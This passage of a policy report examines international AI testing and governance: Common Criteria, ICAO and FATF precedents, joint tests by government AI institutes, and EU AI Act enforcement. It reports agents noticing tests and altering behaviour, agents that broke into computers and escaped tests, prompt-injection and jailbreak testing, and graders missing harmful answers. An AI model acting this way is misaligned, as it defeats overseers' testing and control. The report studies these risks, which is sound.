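The rules for building trust would be the easiest to apply to AI. Testing centres could visit one another, review completed evaluations and admit new centres only after a trial. Countries with no testing centre could start by accepting other countries' results and later apply to produce their own. To accept results, they would need enough expertise to understand what a result covers, but not the computers and staff to repeat the tests.

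The tests are much harder to transfer. A protection profile for a firewall works because experts agree on what a firewall should do and can usually test whether it does. Governments have not agreed on what counts as safe behaviour in an AI model. They could still write profiles for narrower matters, such as how a developer protects a model's weights, whether it keeps records of how people use the model, or whether the model resists a fixed set of known attacks. A certificate for these would be useful as long as nobody took it to mean that the model was safe.

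Chance also matters more in AI testing. A switch that accepts a faulty certificate today will normally accept it tomorrow, but an AI model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, and two honest laboratories each run the same test 500 times. Each has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no dangerous answer, so the chance that only one of them sees a problem and they reach opposite verdicts is about 48% (2 × 0.61 × 0.39). With 3,000 attempts each, they would disagree about 9% of the time. A mutual-recognition agreement for AI would have to specify the questions, the number of attempts and the acceptable failure rate.

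Publishing the tests would be a problem too. Patel advises manufacturers to run the laboratory's tests on their own products first, which is sensible for a firewall, because a firewall that passes has the feature being tested. But an AI developer could train a model on the published questions, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. Testing centres would have to keep some questions secret and still persuade foreign governments to accept the scores. That requires more trust than the Common Criteria does, and governments would be least willing to share the most sensitive questions, such as those about weapons.

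Frequent updates are another problem, because a developer may replace a model before a Common Criteria evaluation of it could finish. Reviewing only the changes works if engineers can say which parts of a program they altered and what those parts affect. But further training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so a small update may still require a full set of tests. The product around the model also matters, because a model that can browse the web or run programs presents different risks from the same model in a chat window.

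Patel lists continuous updates and AI components among the open problems for the Common Criteria itself. One answer is automated tests that a centre can repeat for every version. Another is to certify the developer's procedures for testing and releasing models, which change less often than the models do. This second option could repeat a problem with the Orange Book, whose evaluators demanded so much paperwork that companies hired people to write design documents that the engineers building the products did not use.

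Centres could prepare for mutual recognition by testing the same model separately and working out why their results differed, as government AI institutes have begun to do. The Common Criteria's sponsors also ran trial evaluations before asking anyone to accept a foreign certificate, and rewrote much of the first version as a result.

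## Aviation and financial crime: global standards, regional bodies and market access

Aviation and the fight against money laundering each have an international body that judges whether governments supervise their own industries properly, whereas Common Criteria certificates cover individual products. Neither body can do much to punish a government that fails, so the pressure comes from other countries, which may refuse new flights or make payments slow and expensive. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI, partly to avoid relying on the UN Security Council.

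### Aviation standards and audits

Fifty-two governments met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree on how civil aircraft would fly between countries after the war. They signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December, after about a month of negotiation. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Governments had a strong reason to agree quickly, because an airline can't run international routes unless other countries let it land.

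ICAO's standards cover matters such as pilots' licences, flight recorders and collision warnings. A panel of technical experts drafts each standard, a commission of 19 specialists reviews it, and a council of 36 states adopts it by a two-thirds majority, according to a case study in Microsoft's collection. The standard then takes effect unless more than half of all members object within three months, so no single government can veto it. A country that intends to deviate can notify ICAO of a "difference", but other countries may then refuse to approve its airlines.

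By 1992 some members doubted that others could supervise their own aviation industries. ICAO began mandatory audits in January 1999, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. Its auditors examine governments and leave the airlines to national regulators. They work through a standard list of questions on eight elements of supervision, including aviation law, the qualifications of inspectors and the follow-up of safety problems. ICAO calculates the score as follows:

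Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Nigeria, for example, scored 70% in one audit, below the 75% mark, and had 60 to 90 days to close the gaps, according to Aviation Metric's *Nigeria’s NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%*.

Every question counts equally, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a missing inspector. ICAO therefore also issues a "significant safety concern" when a government lets an airline or airport operate below minimum standards, creating an immediate risk. It sends the details to all members. In a paper for its 2025 assembly, ICAO counted nine unresolved concerns, one dating from 2018, and named Russia among the countries where it had found them.

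By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states, including the most powerful ones, which compulsory nuclear inspections do not cover. The Air Current reported that ICAO had audited the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and found no significant safety concern.

### Closing the airports

ICAO cannot stop an airline from flying, but the FAA can keep one out of the United States. The FAA began assessing foreign regulators after a Colombian airliner crashed in New York in 1990. It puts a country in Category 1 if its government meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and in Category 2 if it does not.

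The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its rating in September 2023. The penalty was mild enough for the United States to use against a neighbour, but it still held back Mexican airlines' growth in their most important foreign market for more than two years.

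Other large markets have their own rules. The EU bans individual airlines it considers unsafe, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country that wants its airlines to fly to all three therefore has good reason to meet ICAO's standards.

The FAA makes its decisions alone, however, and has changed the procedure several times. In 2022 it introduced informal talks to give a country the chance to fix problems before a downgrade. It suspended that policy two years later because the people affected found it unclear, according to Aviation Week. A government might reasonably prefer a judgment from ICAO to one from a foreign regulator whose country's airlines compete on the same routes.

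Small countries often cannot afford enough specialist inspectors, so some share them through regional safety organisations. For example, six Eastern Caribbean states have a joint aviation authority, which also ties their reputations together. All six share a single Category 2 rating in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). ICAO assesses regional organisations as well as states, but each state remains legally responsible for its own oversight.

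Europe has gone further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft types for all EU countries, and the EU and the United States have agreed to accept many of each other's safety approvals. This agreement was easier to arrange because both already followed ICAO's standards. Regional aviation bodies mostly apply global rules that ICAO wrote before those bodies existed.

### Have the audits made flying safer?

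Government oversight has improved since the audits began, but more in staffing than in resolving safety problems. According to ICAO (2025), the average score for having qualified technical staff rose from 48.5% in 2014 to 63.2% in 2024, while the average for resolving safety problems rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%. Only 86 states had reached an overall score of 75%. Asian Aviation reports that oversight improved further in 2025, but that resolving safety problems was still among the main weaknesses.

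The audits' effect on the number of accidents is harder to measure. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for the audits, because they did not exist for most of that period and aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly. The accident rate also fluctuates from year to year, rising from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety*.

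Individual cases are better evidence of what changes a government's behaviour. Mexico improved its oversight after losing access to new routes. Kyrgyzstan resolved a serious concern from a 2016 audit after ICAO and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff. Both countries received practical help as well as pressure, so neither case shows that restrictions alone would have been enough.

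### Money laundering and the power of a list

The G7 group of industrial democracies founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, when drug traffickers were moving their profits through the international banking system. One country with lax rules could give criminals a way into banks everywhere else. FATF's 40 recommendations for governments cover, for example, how banks check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FATF later added rules on terrorist financing and digital assets.

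FATF is not a treaty organisation, and its recommendations have no legal force until governments put them into national law. Members still promise to carry them out and to undergo "mutual evaluations" by officials from other countries. The evaluators first compare the country's laws with the recommendations. They then visit to judge how well the laws work against 11 expected outcomes, and the country has to provide evidence such as investigations and convictions. FATF publishes the reports.

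Nine regional bodies use the same method to evaluate countries that mostly do not belong to FATF. They include the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group. Through them, FATF has spread its recommendations to some 200 economies, though it has only about 40 members. Regional evaluators often know the local languages and legal systems. They may also be tempted to be lenient towards a neighbour that will soon evaluate their own country, although a common method makes a lenient report easier to notice.

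The strongest pressure comes from two public lists, which FATF has published in their present form since 2010 and updates three times a year. The "grey list" names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them. The "black list" names the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. Foreign banks then tend to charge customers from listed countries more and take longer to process their payments, because handling dirty money could cost a bank far more than losing those customers. Most of this happens without government sanctions, so a powerful ally is not enough to protect a listed country.

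Julia Morse, a political scientist who contributed to Microsoft's collection, considers this market pressure extremely effective. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. But a country can pass a law without enforcing it, and nobody knows how much compliance has reduced money laundering. The UN's estimate of the amount laundered each year, 2–5% of the world's GDP, is too imprecise to show a trend. The lists have probably done more to change laws than to reduce crime.

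### Rules written by a few

If FATF has about 40 members and 200 economies follow its recommendations, some 160 of them follow rules they had no vote on. They can refuse, but that may hurt their banks and exporters. Countries in the regional bodies take part in evaluations and have some voice in FATF's discussions, but no right to help decide.

Christina Skinner, who wrote the chapter on finance in Microsoft's collection, also complains that the officials who agree these rules are unelected and that the public often cannot find out who sits in the working groups. Industry lobbyists could therefore influence a standard unnoticed, and legislators may eventually object to rules they never debated.

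The same informality has advantages. Morse argues that governments accept tougher monitoring and more frequent changes when the rules are not legally binding. FATF also lets countries focus on their biggest risks, which gives poorer governments some flexibility. These are good reasons to start with a small group, but not to exclude the other countries permanently.

ICAO is fairer in this respect, since all its members can object to a new standard. But a country's vote in ICAO does not protect it from a downgrade by US regulators. An AI agreement could likewise give every country a say in the standards while leaving the real power with whoever controls the largest markets.

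### Certifying countries rather than companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that met them. It would cover civilian frontier models but not systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Two of the proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft, though they did not write on the company's behalf.

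To earn a certificate, a country might have to license:

- the development and release of models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP;
- the companies that train them;
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips.

A developer would tell its national regulator about the training data, hardware and procedures before it started training. The developer or an outside tester would then assess the risks. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed companies and report customers who trained frontier models. Because the licences would cover development as well as sale, they could have applied to the break-ins during testing in 2026.

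National regulators would do most of the inspecting, mainly to protect commercial and military secrets. An American company would show its methods to American officials, and the international organisation would check whether those officials were doing their job. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, much as the Eastern Caribbean states share inspectors.

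This arrangement depends heavily on the home regulator. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's safety certification to Boeing, and other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval. An AI regulator might also be too close to a company that its government regards as a national asset, and foreign auditors who see only the regulator's paperwork could easily miss this.

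Members would use access to their markets to put pressure on other countries, an idea that also appears in the Paris Call of 2026. They would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. The organisation could make both rules a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own access to the other members' markets. Governments often leave enforcement of an agreement to others, and this condition would give each of them a reason to do its share.

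An import ban would be much harder to enforce for AI than for aviation. Officials can see which country an aircraft comes from when it lands, but a new medicine may contain no trace of the model that helped design it, and a copied model can cross a border unnoticed. Members would need companies to keep records of the AI they used, perhaps along with the chip-based checks described earlier. The ban would be easiest to apply to big online services, whose suppliers are known.

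International trade law would probably allow such restrictions if they really protected safety and did not favour domestic companies. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government may have to show that its measure has an important purpose, helps to achieve it and restricts trade no more than necessary. Trager and colleagues think that restrictions based on an agreed international standard could pass this test. An excluded country would probably argue that safety was an excuse for protectionism, particularly if the members were trying to build up their own AI companies.

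### When would a developer comply?

A developer has a financial reason to comply if

p × s × R × m > C

where R is its annual revenue, s is the share that comes from member markets, and m is the profit it loses for each dollar of lost revenue. The chance that members really enforce the ban is p, and C is the annual cost of compliance.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and loses 50 cents of profit for every dollar of sales it gives up. To comply, it would spend $400 million a year on testing, security and licences. Slower releases would also cut its worldwide revenue by 5%, or $1 billion, and so its profit by $500 million, bringing the total cost of compliance to $900 million a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the decision to comply depends on the size of the member markets and on whether the developer believes it would lose access to them.

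| Share of revenue from member markets | Loss if members certainly enforce the ban | Expected loss if there is a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $0.33 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 80% | $8 billion | $2.67 billion |

If enforcement is certain, compliance is just worthwhile for a developer that earns 10% of its revenue in members' markets. If the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is one in three, those markets must provide about 27%.

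The cost of compliance also depends on what the rules require. If they barred the developer from releasing its best model anywhere, and this cut its revenue by 40%, it would lose $4 billion in profit. Leaving the member markets, which provide 30% of its revenue, would cost it only $3 billion, so it would leave. Market access is therefore better suited to enforcing tests and security rules than to enforcing a ban on frontier development, such as the one in the MIRI draft.

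The organisation would certify countries, so even a willing developer could not obtain certification by itself. If its government refused to join, the developer could spend the $900 million and still be shut out of member markets. It could lobby its government or move its training to a member country. Members could also agree to admit individual foreign companies that accepted inspection, but governments would then have less reason to seek certification for the whole country.

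### If the leading AI state stays out

The United States is the most important case because it has many of the leading developers, a huge domestic market and much of the chip technology. If it stayed out, American companies could keep their domestic sales, and the members would lose their strongest means of restricting chip exports. By banning American models, the members would also deny themselves some of the best AI systems. A government whose hospitals and businesses already depended on an American model might well postpone the ban, and developers would expect this.

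The damage could spread if members had to enforce the ban to stay certified. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could follow, until only a weaker agreement or none remained. Morse attributes much of the success of ICAO, FATF and the IAEA to support from powerful countries such as the United States, so the precedents offer little evidence that a similar system would work without such support.

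Europe has tried to impose rules on foreign airlines against the wishes of larger powers. In 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress moved to shield American ones. By the end of the year the EU was backing down on flights to and from other continents. ICAO later agreed a weaker global scheme, and China and Russia declined to join its voluntary phase, which runs until the end of 2026. Having one of the world's most valuable aviation markets did not give the EU enough leverage to overcome resistance from both the United States and China.

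Other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. China grounded it the day after the second crash in March 2019, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. Acting first was easier because airlines had other aircraft to fly and two similar crashes within five months had made the danger hard to deny. Countries might do the same after a serious AI accident, especially if they could switch to another model.

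If China stayed out, the United States and its allies could refuse to buy Chinese AI services, but they would find it much harder to keep out models whose weights Chinese companies had published. China might still join if it helped write the standards, since it too has an interest in keeping dangerous systems away from criminals and terrorists.

A smaller group could start without either country by agreeing on standards and auditing one another, and add the trade restrictions later. The Paris climate agreement took effect only once at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. AI restrictions could similarly wait until members represented a fixed share of the world market. In the example above, members that accounted for 30% of a developer's revenue could barely make compliance worthwhile if the developer doubted they would carry out their threat, so they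 would have good reason to wait for more countries to join.

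## The network of government AI institutes and its joint tests

Nine countries and the European Union already test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group is the nearest thing to a working network of AI testbeds, and it operates without a treaty or trade restrictions. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Each takes part through an AI institute or a similar government office.

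### From Seoul to San Diego

The network began with a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The institutes launched it at their first meeting, in San Francisco on 21 November, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). Around the time of the meeting, they announced the results of a first joint test and more than $11 million in funding for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

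A week later, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) pointed to two threats. The British government seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over models for testing, and it was unclear whether the US institute would last. The US institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025. In a statement about that meeting, NIST (2026) said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

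The members dropped "safety" from the network's name after the San Diego meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change the following week, and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the British institute's statement to Monday, 8 December. The new name describes the members' work more accurately, since they had mostly been studying how to test models, but it also implies less of a commitment to act if a model does badly.

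### What the members can do together

The members can pool staff, methods and language skills. The network has tested models in Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi, and few institutes could find graders for all three on their own.

The network has no treaty and no right to inspect companies, and its members don't have to follow its guidance or act on a bad result. It also has no guaranteed access to models, though some members have made their own arrangements with developers. For example, before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave the company their findings, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They published only the American results on biological capabilities. For the joint exercises, the members have mostly chosen open-weight models,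 which anyone can download. These are convenient for studying methods, but an agreement on frontier models would also have to cover models whose weights companies keep private.

The network does not include China or any Latin American country. Before the San Francisco meeting, *Safer together*, an article based on a report by the non-profit organisation The Future Society, urged the network to approach a Chinese-led AI centre for the BRICS countries, the African Union and ASEAN. It suggested the EU's membership as a model for other regional institutes, but the EU is still the only regional member. Kenya is the only African member. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed every member except Kenya as attending a meeting in July 2025, although Kenya had written some of the tasks for the exercise that the network published at that meeting.

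The same article discussed who should run the network. Members could take turns, one country could host a permanent secretariat, or an organisation such as the UN or the OECD could do it. The members made the UK coordinator for 2026. This avoids the delays of a large organisation, but it leaves the network dependent on one government's priorities. The article also proposed that members accept one another's evaluations, as Common Criteria countries accept certificates, but the joint tests show that the network's members are still far from being able to do so.

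### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models tested | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Second exercise, February 2025: languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | About 700 prompts in English, translated in full or in part into nine other languages |
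| Second exercise: cybersecurity | United Kingdom | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each |
| Third exercise, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models, one of them open-weight | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Third exercise: cybersecurity | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each in the standard set-up |

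The three institutes ran the pilot to learn how to run a test jointly, so they accepted two benchmarks, on school mathematics and reading comprehension, that were probably too easy to tell good models apart, as NIST acknowledged. Their experts met weekly, and each team recorded its choices. According to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, the pilot drew attention to how much small differences in method, and in how testers optimise a model, can affect the results.

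The members applied this lesson in the cybersecurity part of the second exercise. They agreed on the prompts in advance and used Inspect, a testing program that the British institute created. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the results faster to review.

**Languages.** The rest of the second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). A third model graded the answers, then people who knew each language checked them and made the final judgement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people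 accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's.

The two models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the main weakness. In the Japanese team's tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

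The model that graded the answers reached a different verdict from human graders in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For instance, one prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The answer mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need, and the grading model accepted it although the human grader did not.

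Human graders also disagreed with each other. French and English graders reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection because they disagreed about how much detail makes an answer usable. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that some prompts no longer tested misuse under Canadian law. For example, the copyright on T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy it there was not an offence. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may have come from the graders.

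**Agents and fraud.** The third exercise covered agents. Singapore's testers gave them simulated tools, such as email or a payment system, and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest looked harmless but were easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

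Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the other passed 23%. The best results for any combination of model and risk were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the previous exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

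The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it combines safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it could not complete it, which happened in roughly 30% of those tasks in English. Incompetence could also help an agent pass. Hidden instructions were less likely to mislead agents in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that the agents could not follow them. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The French team recommends a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

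Grading was less reliable for agents than it had been for chat. One grading model disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Even simple averages varied between teams. The Canadian team gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1% and the French team gives it as 60%, possibly because they differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could grade.

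**Agents and hacking.** The EU's AI Office and two other members of the network ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part, but the testers used its version of one benchmark. The three institutes began with the same set-up, then changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt or the tools.

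The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. In one set of runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode, which has 79 fairly easy tasks, and in about 10% on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks. Two institutes that used different benchmarks could therefore report very different levels of hacking ability for the same model.

### When two laboratories disagree

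Suppose two laboratories each give a model 200 prompts. The first records unsafe answers to 24 of them (12%) and the second to 36 (18%). The second result looks half as bad again, but a different choice of prompts would have given each laboratory a somewhat different figure. If each drew its prompts independently from the same large pool, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

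The gap of six points is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the tests have not yet established whether the laboratories' true rates differ. If the true rates were 12% and 18%, each laboratory would need about 550 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The calculation changes if both laboratories used the same 200 prompts, because they can then compare the results one by one. Suppose the second laboratory recorded all 24 of the first one's failures plus 12 more. If chance alone decided which laboratory recorded the failure in each disagreement, the same laboratory would record all 12 only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The laboratories would have good reason to look for a cause, and they would know which 12 answers to read first. To make this comparison, they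 need to exchange the result for each prompt, not only the percentages.

**Graders** could explain the difference. If the true failure rate is 18% and the first laboratory's grading model misses a third of unsafe answers, that laboratory will report 12%, even if everything else is identical. The grading model in the second exercise missed more than that. Japanese graders judged 400 answers from each model and found 111 unacceptable in total, of which the grading model caught 52, or 47%. It still agreed with people about whether an answer was acceptable more than 90% of the time, because most answers were acceptable and it never rejected one that people had accepted. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to show that a grader catches most unacceptable answers.

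How a laboratory scores repeated attempts can also change a result. One model in the third exercise solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Some laboratories report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of tasks solved at least once. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). Both figures are correct, but comparing one with the other would badly mislead a government.

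Prompts and settings affect some models more than others. Temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by 39%. The other model's score barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited its choice of words. The report's analysis and charts identify the sensitive model as Model E, but its list of key findings names Model F. Using the same settings for both models may not be fair, since those settings might suit only one of them. Changing the agents' prompts had no significant effect on these tests overall.

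Tools and the computers that agents run on also affect test results. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both models mostly found workarounds, but on Intercode one used 13 times as much text and the other 120 times as much. A laboratory with a tighter limit on text might have recorded many more failures. Some tasks were also faulty. One prompt referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. These faults do not explain every failure, since the models could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but they probably made both models look less capable than they were.

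**Model versions** can differ even when they share a name. A company that hosts a model may store its weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises testers to record the provider as well as the version, and to investigate if their first results are far from published scores.

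**Inconsistent vocabulary** also causes problems. A workshop on AI testing at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, found that testers' vocabularies only partly overlap. For example, the network's guidance uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole process. In the report on the third exercise, a high "pass rate" means a safer agent in the fraud tests but one more capable of hacking in the cybersecurity tests. If a shared certificate gave only a pass rate, readers could easily interpret it the wrong way round.

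### The guidance of July 2026

The network completed its first guidance for testers in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it on 24 July. The guidance is voluntary and covers tests graded by a program or another model. It aims to help organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

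Its main rule on comparability is that testers should always grade answers the same way, but may vary prompts and settings if they want to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Testers should also check any model used for grading against human graders, repeat each question several times, report the uncertainty and keep full records. Two laboratories could use those records to trace most of the differences described above.

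The guidance also warns testers against adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, because that would inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test. This works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but Cybench has only 40 tasks, so holding back a quarter would leave ten for the final test. If a model solved half of those, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points, too large for most comparisons. The network acknowledges that the right split depends on the number of questions, but the bigger problem is the shortage of hard, realistic tasks, which are expensive to write.

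The guidance omits much of what a safety agreement would need. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps someone do harm, or how to interpret the results. It also leaves out agents, although many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to other documents for the additional problems agents raise, such as how reliable they are and how to isolate them during a test.

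After San Diego, members had already listed some unanswered questions in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not agreed whether every test should start from a specific scenario of harm, or how flexible a standard report should be. They also wanted to know what to test first with limited resources, how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it, and what to publish.

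The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since suggested to the last three questions. France's institute would first ask which decision a test is meant to inform, then start with quick tests and go deeper only if they find something. Singapore's would test systems in realistic conditions and judge how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome. Canada's would publish as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous details such as successful jailbreaks or questions about weapons. Withholding these details from the public is reasonable, but another institute cannot repeat a test without the questions, so members would still need a way to share them in confidence.

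Agents are next on the network's list, but they may behave differently if something in a task suggests that it is a test. In the English fraud tests, agents showed signs of this at least seven times. One produced a false identity for an application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Testers can count how often agents mention that they suspect a test, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often they suspect one without mentioning it. More realistic tests would give agents fewer clues, but they often require real tools and internet access, and the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests. The network will therefore need common rules for containing agents as well as for scoring them.

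## Europe: the AI Act and a treaty open to other regions

The European Union, unlike the network of AI institutes, can compel developers to act, because its AI Act binds any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI that countries in any region may join.

### Duties for general-purpose models

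In 2021, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The EU published the final law in July 2024.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for developers of models that pose systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, partly through organised attempts to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.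 Developers who release a model under an open licence are excused from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Independent experts worked out the details in a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta declined that summer. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

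A company that signs the safety chapter begins by writing a framework that states how much risk it will accept. For each new model it must consider four dangers in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with the limits in its framework. Before release it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release it monitors the model and reports serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

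The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must also assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. But developers largely set their own risk limits, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the Code.

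### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

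A fine of that size may deter a large developer less than losing the market would. For the hypothetical developer in the earlier market-access example, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while losing a market with 30% of its revenue would cost it $3 billion in profit each year.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions that same month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also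 received requests.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

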